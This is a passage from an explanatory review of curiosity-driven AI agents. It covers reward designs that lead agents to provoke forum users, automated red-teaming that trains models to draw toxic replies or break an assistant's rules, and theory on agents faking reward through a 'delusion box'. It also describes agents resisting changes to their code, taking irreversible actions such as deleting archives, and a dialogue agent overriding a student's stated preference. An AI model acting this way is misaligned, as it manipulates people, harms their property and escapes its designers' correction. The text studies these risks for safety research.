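The result could change if moderators might ban the agent after each round of replies and it had nowhere else to go. Over 1,100 actions, silent reading gives 2,200 bits. Provocation gives about 3,170 on average if the risk of a ban is 1% per post, but only about 2,170 if it is 2%. An agent that planned over all 1,100 actions would therefore stay quiet at the 2% risk. On the open web, however, a banned agent could move to another forum, so it would lose only the actions needed to find one.

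The 5-bit figure is an assumption, and nobody seems to have measured how provocation affects the entropy of replies. Good questions might draw more varied replies than insults, which might only draw the same few insults in return. The same reward would then favour asking good questions.

*Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) analysed a related reward, the entropy of everything the agent observes. With this reward, an agent that could move freely would divide its time between places in proportion to 2 raised to each place's entropy in bits. In the forum example, the ratio is 32 to 4, so the agent would spend 89% of its reading time in provoked threads. A fully trained surprisal agent would spend all its reading time there, apart from the time it needed for posting.

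Fickinger's group also trained one policy to surprise another, with the two taking turns controlling the same simulated body. The Control policy got more reward when its observations were predictable, and the Explore policy got more when Control's observations were surprising. In the paper's example, Control learned to lock the door to a room full of randomly moving objects. People online have similar defences, such as blocking an account. But Explore was rewarded directly for another policy's surprise, whereas an ordinary curious agent is rewarded only for its own.

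### Training one language model to provoke another

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before someone else does. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, trained a small language model, GPT-2, to write prompts that would draw toxic replies from a target model. Agents trained only for toxicity tend to find a few prompts that work and repeat them, so the team added rewards for novelty:

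reward = toxicity of reply − w₁ × departure from original model + w₂ × randomness + new wording + new meaning

A hate-speech classifier scored the toxicity of each reply from 0 to 1. The departure term (weight 0.001) kept the agent's language close to the original GPT-2's. The randomness term (weight 0.01) discouraged it from always choosing the same prompts. The wording term compared short sequences of words with those in the agent's earlier prompts, and the meaning term compared numerical representations of whole sentences. In tests where the target answered instructions, the team also penalised gibberish.

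They compared this agent with four others:

- an agent trained for toxicity, with the same penalty for departing from the original model
- an agent with an additional reward for drawing varied replies
- an untrained model prompted to provoke toxic replies
- the same untrained model, with examples of successful prompts

One test targeted a version of GPT-2 that continued film reviews, and each method generated 100,000 prompts. The curious agent drew about as many toxic replies as the other trained agents, using more varied prompts. The team then generated 40,000 prompts per method against two models that followed instructions, GPT2-alpaca and Dolly-v2-7B. The curious agent drew more toxic replies from these models than the others did, again with more varied prompts.

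The hardest target was LLaMA2-7b-chat. Its developers had trained it with human feedback to avoid toxic replies and had reported a toxicity rate of 0% on a standard set of prompts. The curious agent found 196 prompts that drew replies the classifier judged toxic.

Some of the published examples look more like classifier mistakes than toxic replies. When asked about the most important thing a child can do for a parent, the target replied that children cannot provide any support. The classifier gave this an 85% chance of being toxic. The reply is absurd, but few people would call it hate speech. The agent earned a reward for misclassified replies like this one, just as it did for truly toxic ones.

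Hong and colleagues also asked 16 people, including some of the researchers, to try to provoke the same model. None of their 100 prompts succeeded. This is weak evidence that the agent was better than people. If the agent generated 40,000 prompts, as in the other instruction tests, about one in 200 succeeded. At that rate, 100 of its prompts chosen at random would all fail about 60% of the time.

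### What the novelty rewards did

Hong's novelty rewards depended only on the agent's prompts. The target's replies affected the reward only through their toxicity. The agent therefore earned reward for provoking toxic replies and for varying its prompts.

The team tested the terms separately on the film-review task. More randomness alone increased variety only slightly. Rewarding new wording made the prompts more varied in both wording and meaning, and all the terms together gave the most variety without reducing toxicity. The paper reports no results for an agent with only the novelty rewards. According to the formula, such an agent would have no reason to provoke toxic replies, because it could earn just as much from unusual prompts that drew harmless ones. Hong and colleagues warn that the novelty rewards must be weighted carefully so that they don't dominate.

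The agent rewarded for varied replies is closer to one that seeks surprises from others. In the published samples from Dolly, it repeatedly asked almost the same crude question and received different answers. This looks like the noisy-TV problem, with the target's random word choice supplying the variety, though the agent also had a toxicity reward. An agent with a similar reward on a forum might find one reliable provocation and keep posting it.

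### Later red-teaming agents

Later work mostly kept separate rewards for novelty and success. *RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared five training methods, including Hong's. One newer method, DiveR-CT, set a limit on gibberish instead of applying a fixed penalty. Another, CALM, rewarded novelty as the agent wrote each part of a prompt, instead of only at the end. No method scored above 0.5 on a combined measure of toxicity and diversity, but the tests used only GPT-2, as both attacker and target.

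*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) first generates varied attack goals and then trains an agent to achieve them. It rewards the agent for diversity in the style of its attacks, so the agent can change its method without abandoning the goal.

In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to pose as a customer of an AI flight-booking assistant and get it to break any of 20 rules, such as the rule that it must ask for confirmation before booking. The agent earned full credit the first time the assistant broke a rule in a conversation, half credit the second time and nothing after that. It also earned more for violations that had been rare in training, for reaching new stages of a booking and for behaving like a plausible customer.

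Unlike Hong's, this novelty reward depends on what the other system does. After training, the best agent got the assistant to break 60% of the rules at least once in 50 conversations, compared with 35% for a larger untrained model. The other rewards and the training itself could also explain this difference. The novelty reward counted only violations of rules the designers had listed, so a surprising but permitted reply earned no novelty bonus.

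A target that keeps learning may not offer endless novelty. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), updating the defending model delayed the narrowing of the attacks, but by the 24th iteration they were about as narrow as without updates. The study aimed to trace the cause of the narrowing rather than prevent it with a diversity reward, so it doesn't show how an agent with a strong novelty reward would behave.

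### Breaking confident predictions

Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to be Understood*, asked whether curiosity would make two agents seek each other's company. The agents moved around a circle, and each felt a buzz when it crossed the other agent, a stationary object, or the other agent's "shadow", a point that moved with that agent but could not feel anything.

A small neural network predicted whether the agent would feel a buzz at the next step and gave its confidence, p. The agent's curiosity reward was:

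1 − p if the prediction was right

pⁿ if the prediction was wrong

With n = 4, for example, the rewards are:

| Confidence | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.96 |

The agent gets the most reward when its actions prove a confident prediction wrong. Fernando and colleagues compare this to a scientist designing an experiment to contradict a strong expectation.

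The reward still makes noise attractive to the agent. If the network correctly assigns a 50% chance to each side of a coin toss, the average reward is 0.28. If it is 90% confident but right only half the time, the average is 0.38. The agent can therefore get more reward from a source that misleads the network than from one the network correctly treats as random.

Over five runs, the curious agents showed no overall preference for each other. They briefly showed a strong preference for each other around iteration 200, but later spent time with the objects and shadows too. Fernando's group explain that the network always has weaknesses, and an agent can find them while interacting with a stationary object.

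The agents did come to prefer each other when the researchers replaced curiosity with social rewards. One reward was for imitating and being imitated, and another was for influencing and being influenced. The researchers measured influence by how well one agent's behaviour predicted the other's. The preference remained when they delayed the agents' actions, so that the agents had to anticipate each other. *PIMAEX* (2025) also rewards agents for influencing one another, but combines this with a curiosity reward.

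In a further test, one agent earned points when its partner was in a particular half of the circle, but the partner earned nothing for being there. The first agent learned to lead its partner to the correct half with the influence rewards, but the partner didn't cooperate without them. The partner's social reward made it easier to steer. Someone online might similarly steer a curious agent by reacting to it in interesting ways.

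### Learning progress and cooperation

A reward for learning progress gives the forum agent less reason to provoke people. If the agent tests its model on new replies, its total reward is the fall in average surprisal. It can gain at most 4 bits from silent reading, as surprisal falls from 6 bits to 2, and at most 1 bit from provoking people, as surprisal falls from 6 bits to 5.

An agent would gain more from provoking people if their reactions followed complicated rules that it could learn. *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (Kim, Sano et al., 2020) gives the example of a baby playing peekaboo. A ball is too easy to predict and rustling leaves are too hard, but the baby can learn to anticipate a parent's expressions and bring them about.

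One experiment placed a curious agent in the middle of a simulated room, where it could only turn to look at the characters around it. Some characters stood still, some moved regularly, some moved randomly and some behaved like living things. The agent's learning-progress reward compared its current world model with a slowly changing average of earlier versions, which helped it persist with difficult subjects. In a mixed room, the agent learned to predict seven of the eight lifelike behaviours faster than agents with other curiosity rewards, and its final model was more accurate for six. These results favour learning progress, although the error ranges came from the best five of ten runs.

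Most of the characters ignored the agent, but the peekaboo character hid when the agent stared at it, peeked out if the staring continued, and came back when the agent looked away. An agent rewarded for learning progress could therefore have a reason to keep provoking a reaction until it understood that reaction. On the web, an agent bored with one forum might move on to provoking another community, which could react differently and give it something new to learn.

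Cooperation can also compete with provocation under a plain surprisal reward. Suppose a friendly partner sends 100 replies worth 3 bits each after one opening message. The agent gets 300 bits for 101 actions, or about 3 bits per action. Provocation gives 4.5 bits per action if a new forum is always available, but if finding one takes more than about six actions each time, cooperation yields more. So whether the agent cooperates may depend on how easily it can replace the people it drives away.

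### Curiosity about a person

No published experiment appears to show an agent manipulating people for novelty alone. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is probably the nearest case. It rewarded an agent for learning about simulated people.

The agent was a language model that taught a simulated student who preferred either stories or hands-on activities. After each turn, another model estimated the probability of each preference. The agent earned one reward when the estimate became more accurate and another for the quality of the whole conversation.

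The agent with the curiosity reward learned to ask about the student's preference in its first message. An automatic judge preferred its personalisation to that of an agent without the reward in 75% of comparisons, but preferred its overall conversation quality in only 40%. A version that used the logarithm of the accuracy won 74% of comparisons on personalisation and 57.5% on conversation quality.

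Wan and colleagues found that an agent prolonged conversations and made them worse when it was rewarded at every turn for how far the estimate's accuracy was above chance, instead of for improvements in accuracy. Suppose accuracy rises from 50%, which is chance, to 90% after one answer and stays there. Rewarding the improvement gives 0.4 in total, however long the conversation lasts, while rewarding the level above chance gives 0.4 at every turn.

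When Wan's group rewarded certainty about the student instead of accuracy, the agent showed what they call "controlling behavior". It tried to make the student look like someone who preferred hands-on activities, and in one example it insisted on them after the student had asked for stories. This is closer to manipulation than anything in the red-teaming experiments, but the agent was trying to reduce uncertainty, not create surprises. The group also attributed much of the behaviour to the conversation reward, which ignored students' preferences and led to similar behaviour without curiosity.

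Accuracy worked better because the researchers had assigned each student a preference and could check the estimate against it. When an agent talks to strangers online, there is usually no known preference to check against. If its designers used its own certainty instead, they would repeat the version that led the agent in the study to override what the student had asked for.

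## The ideal knowledge-seeking agent and the risk of irreversible actions

Many of the failures so far happen because limited agents mistake noise for something learnable or misjudge their own progress. Theorists have also asked how curiosity would work in the best case, an agent with unlimited computing power. Such an agent can ignore random noise, but it still has reasons to take irreversible actions.

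The theory of knowledge-seeking agents starts from AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. It gives each environment a starting weight that halves with every extra bit in the program's length, so simpler environments start with more weight. After each observation, the agent multiplies each environment's weight by the probability of that observation in that environment, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. AIXI uses these weights as its beliefs and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. A knowledge-seeking agent has the same kind of beliefs but tries to maximise what it learns.

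### Information gain

The measure of learning compares the agent's beliefs after an observation with its beliefs before it:

information gain = sum over all hypotheses of new belief × log₂(new belief ÷ old belief)

This gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of beliefs. To value an action, the agent averages the gain over all possible observations, weighted by the probability it assigns to each.

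Take two coins. The agent knows that the first is fair. The second is equally likely to have a 0.9 or a 0.1 chance of heads. If its first toss comes up heads, the agent's belief in the heads-heavy version rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and its belief in the other falls from 0.5 to 0.1:

gain = 0.9 × log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.5) = about 0.53 bits

Tails would give the same gain. A toss of the fair coin changes no beliefs, so the gain is zero.

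| Toss | Fair coin: surprisal | Fair coin: gain | Second coin: average surprisal | Second coin: average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| 2nd | 1 bit | 0 | 0.68 bits | 0.21 bits |
| 3rd | 1 bit | 0 | 0.59 bits | 0.12 bits |
| 100th | 1 bit | 0 | 0.47 bits | about 0 |
| Total if the agent never stops | unlimited | 0 | unlimited | 1 bit |

On the first toss, a surprisal reward cannot tell the coins apart. Information gain can, because it leaves out the noise that would remain even if the agent knew which coin it had:

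average information gain = average surprisal − average entropy of the hypotheses

For the second coin, that is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. The total gain stops at 1 bit because the agent had only one yes-or-no question to settle.

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, define the gain slightly differently, as the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. The two definitions can give different values for a single toss. If the second coin lands heads and then tails, the agent is back at even odds. The gain from the second toss is then 0.74 bits as a divergence and −0.53 bits as a fall in entropy. Averaged over the possible outcomes of that toss, both definitions give 0.21 bits, so they lead to the same plans.

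### From surprise to knowledge

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) introduced an agent that needs no teacher and aims only to explore its world as well as possible. Aslanides and colleagues describe two versions, one of which uses surprisal. Both reward observations the agent thought unlikely.

Surprisal is a sound choice in a deterministic world because each hypothesis either predicts an observation with certainty or rules it out. The noise term is therefore zero, and surprisal equals information gain. For example, an observation with a probability of one in eight gives 3 bits because it eliminates hypotheses that held seven-eighths of the weight. Orseau proved that, under certain rules for how far ahead the agent plans, its performance approaches the best possible.

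Orseau acknowledged in a 2013 interview with MIRI, an AI safety institute, that in a random world the same agent can get stuck on a noisy TV (*Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*).

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) fixed this by making information gain the goal. The paper showed that this agent does not count noise as information and avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. It also learns to predict the results of actions it does not take. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), an agent with AIXI-style beliefs learns how well its own policy will do, but generally not what would have happened if it had acted differently.

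*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of these agents, puts them in a grid with a source of random observations. The two older versions keep watching the noise, while the information-gain agent explores the grid normally.

On the web, such an agent would ignore the Shuffle link once it knew that the eight pages were equally likely. On the website that Silvers built, a program turns each address into random-looking text. With unlimited computing power, the agent could compare every program that fits the pages it has read there, until it could predict the next page from its link.

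But information gain does not measure whether knowledge is worth having. In the text maze with 1,024 words, suppose the agent considers every set of eight successors equally likely. Learning the right set for one word yields about 65 bits, so learning the whole table yields about 66,000 bits. The agent would eventually stop gaining information from the maze, but before then it could choose hundreds of pages of nonsense over a short article about medicine.

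No real computer can run this agent exactly. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* proves that a program can approximate it only in a weak sense. The program can keep revising its choice of action and will eventually settle on a nearly optimal one, but there may be no way to tell when it has settled.

### The delusion box

An agent might also find a way to produce its own reward. Ring and Orseau examined this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) with an imaginary device called a delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent can give the box a program that changes the next observation before it arrives. At first the box changes nothing.

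They considered four agents with unlimited computing power:

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in its observations | Yes, to show itself the maximum reward |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a goal, as soon as possible | Yes, to show itself those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions | Yes, to make everything predictable |
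| Knowledge-seeking | The weight of the hypotheses it has ruled out | Not consistently |

The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't have to be certain that the box exists before using it. If the agent expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it will start using the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists.

The knowledge-seeking agent learns almost nothing from the box because it wrote the program. Seeing the output may confirm that the box works, but it doesn't rule out any hypotheses about the world behind the box. Orseau made the more general point in the interview that an agent can fake a reward by manipulating its surroundings but cannot fake knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would put there.

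Ring and Orseau offer arguments, not full proofs. Their claim about the knowledge-seeking agent applies to an idealised version that, when it plans, already knows how its environment will respond. They expect the learning version to behave similarly. The agent in their paper is the older kind, designed for deterministic worlds, so if the box could produce true randomness, the agent might become fixated on it, as it would on the television.

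A browser is close to a delusion box, because an agent that can run scripts could rewrite a page before reading it. The ideal agent would have no use for a script that filled the page with pseudorandom text, because it could work out the text in advance. An ordinary agent rewarded for prediction error might run such a script constantly, because its world model is a limited neural network that could keep failing to predict the text.

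Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. Under some simplifying conditions, the reinforcement-learning agent behaves like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because it can give itself the maximum reward for as long as its code stays intact. The knowledge-seeking agent also has to protect its code to keep exploring intelligently, but it gets no reward for survival alone.

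They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But they judge an agent by whether it pursues the aim its designer specified, and an agent that does so can still be dangerous to other people. By the same argument, a knowledge-seeking agent would also have a reason to resist a designer who wanted to change its code.

### Traps for the agent and harm to others

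The information-gain agent avoids traps, which are places where it could learn nothing more whatever it did, because it gives no value to entering them. Orseau notes that the agent's goal is easily misread as being able to predict its whole future. An agent with that goal could jump into a trap where every observation was the same.

This protects the agent's own future learning, and protects other people's property only while the agent can still learn from it. Suppose a web archive holds 1,000 bits that are new to the agent and has an unlabelled button. The button is equally likely to delete the archive permanently or to open a harmless page, so pressing it gives 1 bit of information. The agent expects 1 + 500 = 501 bits if it presses the button first, and gets 1,001 if it reads the archive first and then presses the button.

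A patient knowledge-seeking agent would therefore read the whole archive and then press the button. Half the time, the owner would lose everything. The agent might also learn something from the owner's reaction, which would make pressing the button more attractive. This example follows from the definition of information gain, but no experiment has tested it.

An agent could sometimes learn what a button does by reading a help page instead of pressing it. But unless the page removed all doubt, the agent would still expect to learn something from pressing the button.

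### Killed or incapacitated

The most general result about exploration and permanent mistakes comes from Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They study an agent in a world that never restarts, and they drop the assumption, made in much of reinforcement learning theory, that an agent can get from any state to any other and so recover from every mistake.

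Their theorem is about reward-seeking agents that are certain to become optimal in the long run. This means that in any computable environment, the agent's expected future reward approaches the best that any agent could achieve from the same position. This is a modest requirement, because an agent in a trap counts as optimal if no other behaviour would do better there.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the theorem also assumes that there is "no heaven", meaning that no behaviour in the real environment keeps the agent's rewards close to 1 forever.

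Under these conditions, Cohen's group prove that any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, then the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. The group call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent that can no longer reach anything dangerous in the real world has lost much of its power to act.

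The proof compares two worlds that the agent cannot tell apart. In the first, the agent often comes across a red button, presses it three times and never touches it again. The second is identical, except that a fourth press would bring maximum reward forever. The agent's observations are the same in both worlds, so in the second it also stops after three presses and passes up the best possible future every time it comes across the button. It is therefore not becoming optimal in that world, but the definition requires it to become optimal in every computable world. So the agent cannot stop after three presses, or after any other number.

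The same reasoning applies to any plan, so the agent must try every plan again and again. If one plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving is at most about 37% after 100 attempts and about 0.004% after 1,000.

As a child, one member of the group wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out. He never did, although it bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity.

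### Which agents the theorem covers

Cohen and colleagues name three existing agents for which the result holds even if there is a heaven. Thompson sampling picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if it were true. BayesExp and Inq mostly collect reward but sometimes explore. BayesExp explores when the expected information gain exceeds a shrinking threshold, and Inq explores with a probability that rises with the expected gain. Thompson sampling and BayesExp become optimal only on average over time, so the theorem for them is slightly weaker, and either the event happens or the agent stops having regular opportunities to cause it.

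AIXI avoids this because it can decide that exploring is no longer worthwhile. In the paper's example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until some unknown time, then 1 at every step, but there is a 50% chance that it never gives anything. Trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the action still gives nothing at step 100, the chance that it ever will falls to 1 in 103. One more try is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent gives up. It may miss the larger reward, but it also stops taking risks.

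The theorem does not cover a pure knowledge-seeking agent either, although BayesExp and Inq follow the same policy as that agent when they explore. The proof requires an imagined world that gives maximum reward forever. An agent with finite initial uncertainty has only a finite amount to learn, so no world can give it maximum information forever. The theorem also does not apply to the game agents and website testers in earlier sections, because nothing guarantees that they will become optimal.

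The attraction of untested actions does carry over. A knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to keep pressing a button whose effect it can already predict, but the web has an enormous number of buttons, and the first press of each may teach it something. A single press is enough to send a message or delete the only copy of a file, and neither can be undone.

Applying the theorem to the open internet is an inference, but if it holds there, an agent it covers would eventually order something with a stranger's card or send a false report to the police if it kept getting the chance. Read-only browsing deliberately incapacitates the agent by making many such events inaccessible from the start. The theorem gives no timescale, and it doesn't cover opportunities that come only once.

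### Learning from a mentor

Cohen's group propose a different kind of agent, Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The mentor could be a person or a trusted program. It does not have to be particularly good at the task, but it must avoid the dangers that worry the designer.

Mentee has beliefs about the environment and about how the mentor behaves. It estimates how much it would learn if the mentor took over for one step, two steps and so on, and the probability that it hands over control rises with those estimates. Otherwise, it takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Information gain therefore influences when Mentee hands over control, but the mentor chooses the exploratory actions.

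Cohen and colleagues prove that in the long run, Mentee does at least as well as its mentor and the probability of asking for help falls to zero. This probability falls because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, which is also what limited the coin to 1 bit, so it cannot keep expecting to learn a lot from the mentor. The proof assumes that the mentor's true policy is among those Mentee considers and that Mentee does not plan further and further ahead over time.

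Mentee's test environment was a 10-by-10 grid with traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward on average than Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and the mentor itself. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The other learning agents explored until they fell into a trap.

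On a website, Mentee would watch a person decide which forms to submit, rather than ask a person to approve each submission. Cohen's group think approval is better if the reviewer can recognise every risky action, but they doubt that reviewers can do this in complex environments. A careful person may avoid a dangerous sequence of steps only because it would not occur to them, and might not see the danger if an agent proposed it.

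Mentee explores safely, but while it is collecting reward, it can still do something disastrous because it has generalised badly from what it has seen. The grid was also a very favourable test, since the mentor knew about every trap and there were only 100 cells to learn. A web agent would have far more to learn from its mentor, so it would presumably ask for help much more often at first.

### Can an agent stop asking?

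*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that, in general, any algorithm either asks its mentor for help constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. When the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn by standard methods, however, the paper gives an algorithm that asks less and less often while its safety record approaches the mentor's.

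Even tiny risks compound over a long run, so *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) sets a strict target that the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor should shrink towards zero as runs get longer.

An agent without a mentor could do nothing when a situation looks unfamiliar. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studied an agent that can either abstain, which earns zero reward, or act, which can earn at most 1 but lose any amount. Their method gives useful guarantees when most situations resemble ones the agent already handles well. When every situation is very unfamiliar, the agent has no safe way to discover which actions are worth taking, and a curiosity reward would steer it towards such situations.

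*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) goes furthest in limiting exploration. It describes a pessimistic variant of AIXI that never starts exploring on its own. The agent hands control to a mentor at random times and whenever it loses confidence that it can earn close to the maximum reward. If its mentors are safe, it avoids the actions they would avoid.

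## Language-model agents left without a task

Knowledge-seeking agents explore because their goal requires it, but most agents that browse the web in 2026 are language models working on a user's task, without a curiosity reward. They still open unfamiliar pages, try tools and sometimes describe themselves as curious. Whether they are curious depends on the definition, and a strict definition excludes nearly all of them.

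### What would make an agent curious

Amayuelas and colleagues, a group that includes Schmidhuber, say that a curious agent must do four things:

- predict how its environment will respond to its actions
- improve those predictions during the episode because of what it observes
- choose actions partly for how much they should improve its predictions
- keep the improvement after the observations have left its context window, the limited amount of text a language model can read at once

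To be curious in an open-ended way, it must also decide for itself what is worth predicting.

Their example is an agent that studies a new material. An agent that explores randomly thinks up many hypotheses, tests them in any order, and adds the failures to its context. A curious agent predicts what each possible experiment would show under competing hypotheses, runs the most informative experiment, and uses the result to choose the next.

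Most current agents fail because nothing in them makes and improves predictions in this way. Raising the randomness of a language model's word choices makes its output more varied but doesn't change the model. Some training methods add a "curiosity" bonus based on how improbable the model's own answers are, not on how the world responds. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, stores and reuses programs it has written, but it never scores a prediction, so it can't choose actions to improve one. Research systems such as The AI Scientist come up with their own hypotheses, but people still set the problem.

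A language model's predictions do improve during a session as it reads more about a website, and Amayuelas's group accept that this in-context learning can count as prediction that improves with observation. But the agent still chooses its actions to complete the task, and it loses the improvement when the text drops out of its context. They mention one partial exception, from *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, which trained a policy to maximise the learning progress of a fixed in-context learner. The method worked only when the agent's actions did not change the environment, which would rule out forums, order forms and most other interactive parts of the web.

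They also reject the argument that reinforcement learning makes agents curious by updating their weights, because the updates usually happen between episodes, too late to affect what the agent investigates next. This is a reasonable point about the word "curious", but it matters less for predicting behaviour. An agent trained on a curiosity reward and then released with fixed weights could fall outside their definition and still click on the kinds of things that surprised it during training.

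For systems that outsiders can't inspect, Amayuelas and colleagues say only that curiosity "has not been demonstrated". They propose tests for such systems. For example, a curious agent should prefer the more informative of two actions that are equally useful for its task, and the preference should disappear when its curiosity signal is switched off.

### Ignoring the answer

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested something simpler, which is whether agents follow up a useful surprise. They planted the complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to see it, either as a file called solution.sh or as a command listed in the help text. They then ran three language models on three sets of tasks, with ten attempts at each task:

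| Tasks | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened or used it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday jobs in simulated apps) | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

Both columns are shares of all runs. Among Terminal-Bench runs in which the agent saw the solution, gpt-oss-120b used it 46% of the time and the other two models about 63%. The paper's statement that agents ignore most of the solutions they discover is therefore too strong for Terminal-Bench, though it clearly holds for the other two benchmarks. In AppWorld, the help text even said that the command "returns the complete solution to this task".

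The agents don't seem to have suspected a trap. Engländer's group used a language model to classify the reasoning of two of the models after they passed over a solution, and found no cases of suspicion. In at most 5% of cases, the agent wrote that it preferred its own approach. On SWE-Bench, more than 96% of these agents never mentioned the solution. Renaming the file SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md did not help.

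More reasoning helped. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 11% of runs at its lowest reasoning setting and 37% at its highest. Extra tools lowered the rate. Giving the same model a file editor on SWE-Bench reduced it from 17% to 11% in one agent framework and from 16% to 8% in another. Training on a narrow range of tasks also seemed to lower it. A model trained on AppWorld tasks used the planted command in 3.7% of AppWorld runs, compared with 6.3% for a model trained on a wider range of command-line work.

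The effect of prompts depended on how specific they were. On Terminal-Bench, the rate was 23% with the basic prompt, 29% with an added instruction to explore first, and only 30% when the prompt also said "Be curious" and warned against assuming that the instructions gave the best approach. Telling the agent to investigate every file it discovered raised the rate to 37%. Changing the randomness of the model's word choices made almost no difference.

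This study measures whether an agent notices what is relevant to its task, not whether it seeks out what it can't predict. An agent rewarded for prediction error would have a reason to open an unfamiliar file even if the file were useless. On the web, the inattention that makes these agents miss a solution might also make them miss bait, though nobody has tested that. Extra reasoning helped these agents a lot, so stronger models may be more attentive.

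### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7, on separate copies of a simulated island for thirty hours, without internet access. The prompt described the agent as "naturally curious" and easily bored but gave it no goal. Whenever an agent stopped, a program prompted it to continue.

The agents received the positions of objects as text. They could walk and jump, and they could carry, place or throw things. Every hour, the island returned to its starting state and the agent's context was cleared, but its notes and programs remained.

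The agents climbed hills, stacked cubes into towers, and made up versions of basketball and bowling. One agent found that throwing a rock hard enough created new cubes, then used 31 cubes to spell its name. It also noticed that a block thrown mid-jump went unusually high. It guessed that the block picked up the speed of the jump, predicted that a block thrown on the way down would not go as high, and confirmed the prediction. This comes close to choosing an action to learn from it, although the study did not measure the agents' predictions systematically.

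The agents started out identical but soon diverged. Eight reached the Spire, the island's highest point. Another never stepped onto a raised platform and spent 25 sessions in a row arranging cubes on the ground into figures, including a butterfly, an hourglass and a sailboat. A prediction-error reward would probably not have kept it doing this, because cubes mostly land where the agent puts them.

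Cloos and colleagues then gave these agents four one-hour tasks and compared them with 13 new agents that had no notes. The experienced agents got an average of 10.3 objects onto the Spire, compared with 3.5 for the new agents. Eight experienced agents and two new ones built more than two five-block towers. The experienced agents did no better at building a single tall tower.

The benefit came from the notes, because the model's weights never changed. When the researchers erased every mention of the rock trick from one agent's files, it built an average of two towers, down from six. Six agents had discovered the mid-jump throw, which the island's designers hadn't known was possible.

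Notes could also preserve mistakes. Agent 7 wrote that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. This was false, and its towers became significantly taller after the researchers erased the belief. A curiosity reward might not have corrected it, because the agent could only be surprised if it tried placing blocks again.

The comparison shows that thirty hours of experience helped, but not that freedom or curiosity did. Testing whether they did would require another group of agents that spent the same time on, for example, assigned exercises.

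The curious persona was neither necessary nor sufficient for the range of activities seen in the Claude agents. Cloos and colleagues ran five more Claude agents without it and with a shorter system prompt, and saw no clear difference in that range. Agents built on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 had the persona but did far less. Only one of the five GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower. The behaviour probably depends more on how each model was trained, though the study doesn't identify what in the training was responsible.

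### Free weeks on the internet

The AI Village, run by AI Digest, gives several language-model agents their own computers, internet access and a group chat. In late August 2025, the agents had a week to do whatever they liked. According to AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to*, Claude Opus 4 played the number puzzle 2048, Claude Opus 4.1 tried Sudoku, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote an eight-article newsletter about AI. OpenAI's o3 spent days looking for a spreadsheet that the organisers said had never existed. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote reports about faults in the platform, but most of these faults were probably its own mistakes.

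Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote this summary, which carries a warning about possible inaccuracies and contains at least one. According to the summary, Opus 4 made a 512 tile on the first day and its first 128 tile on the last, but a player has to make 128 tiles before making a 512.

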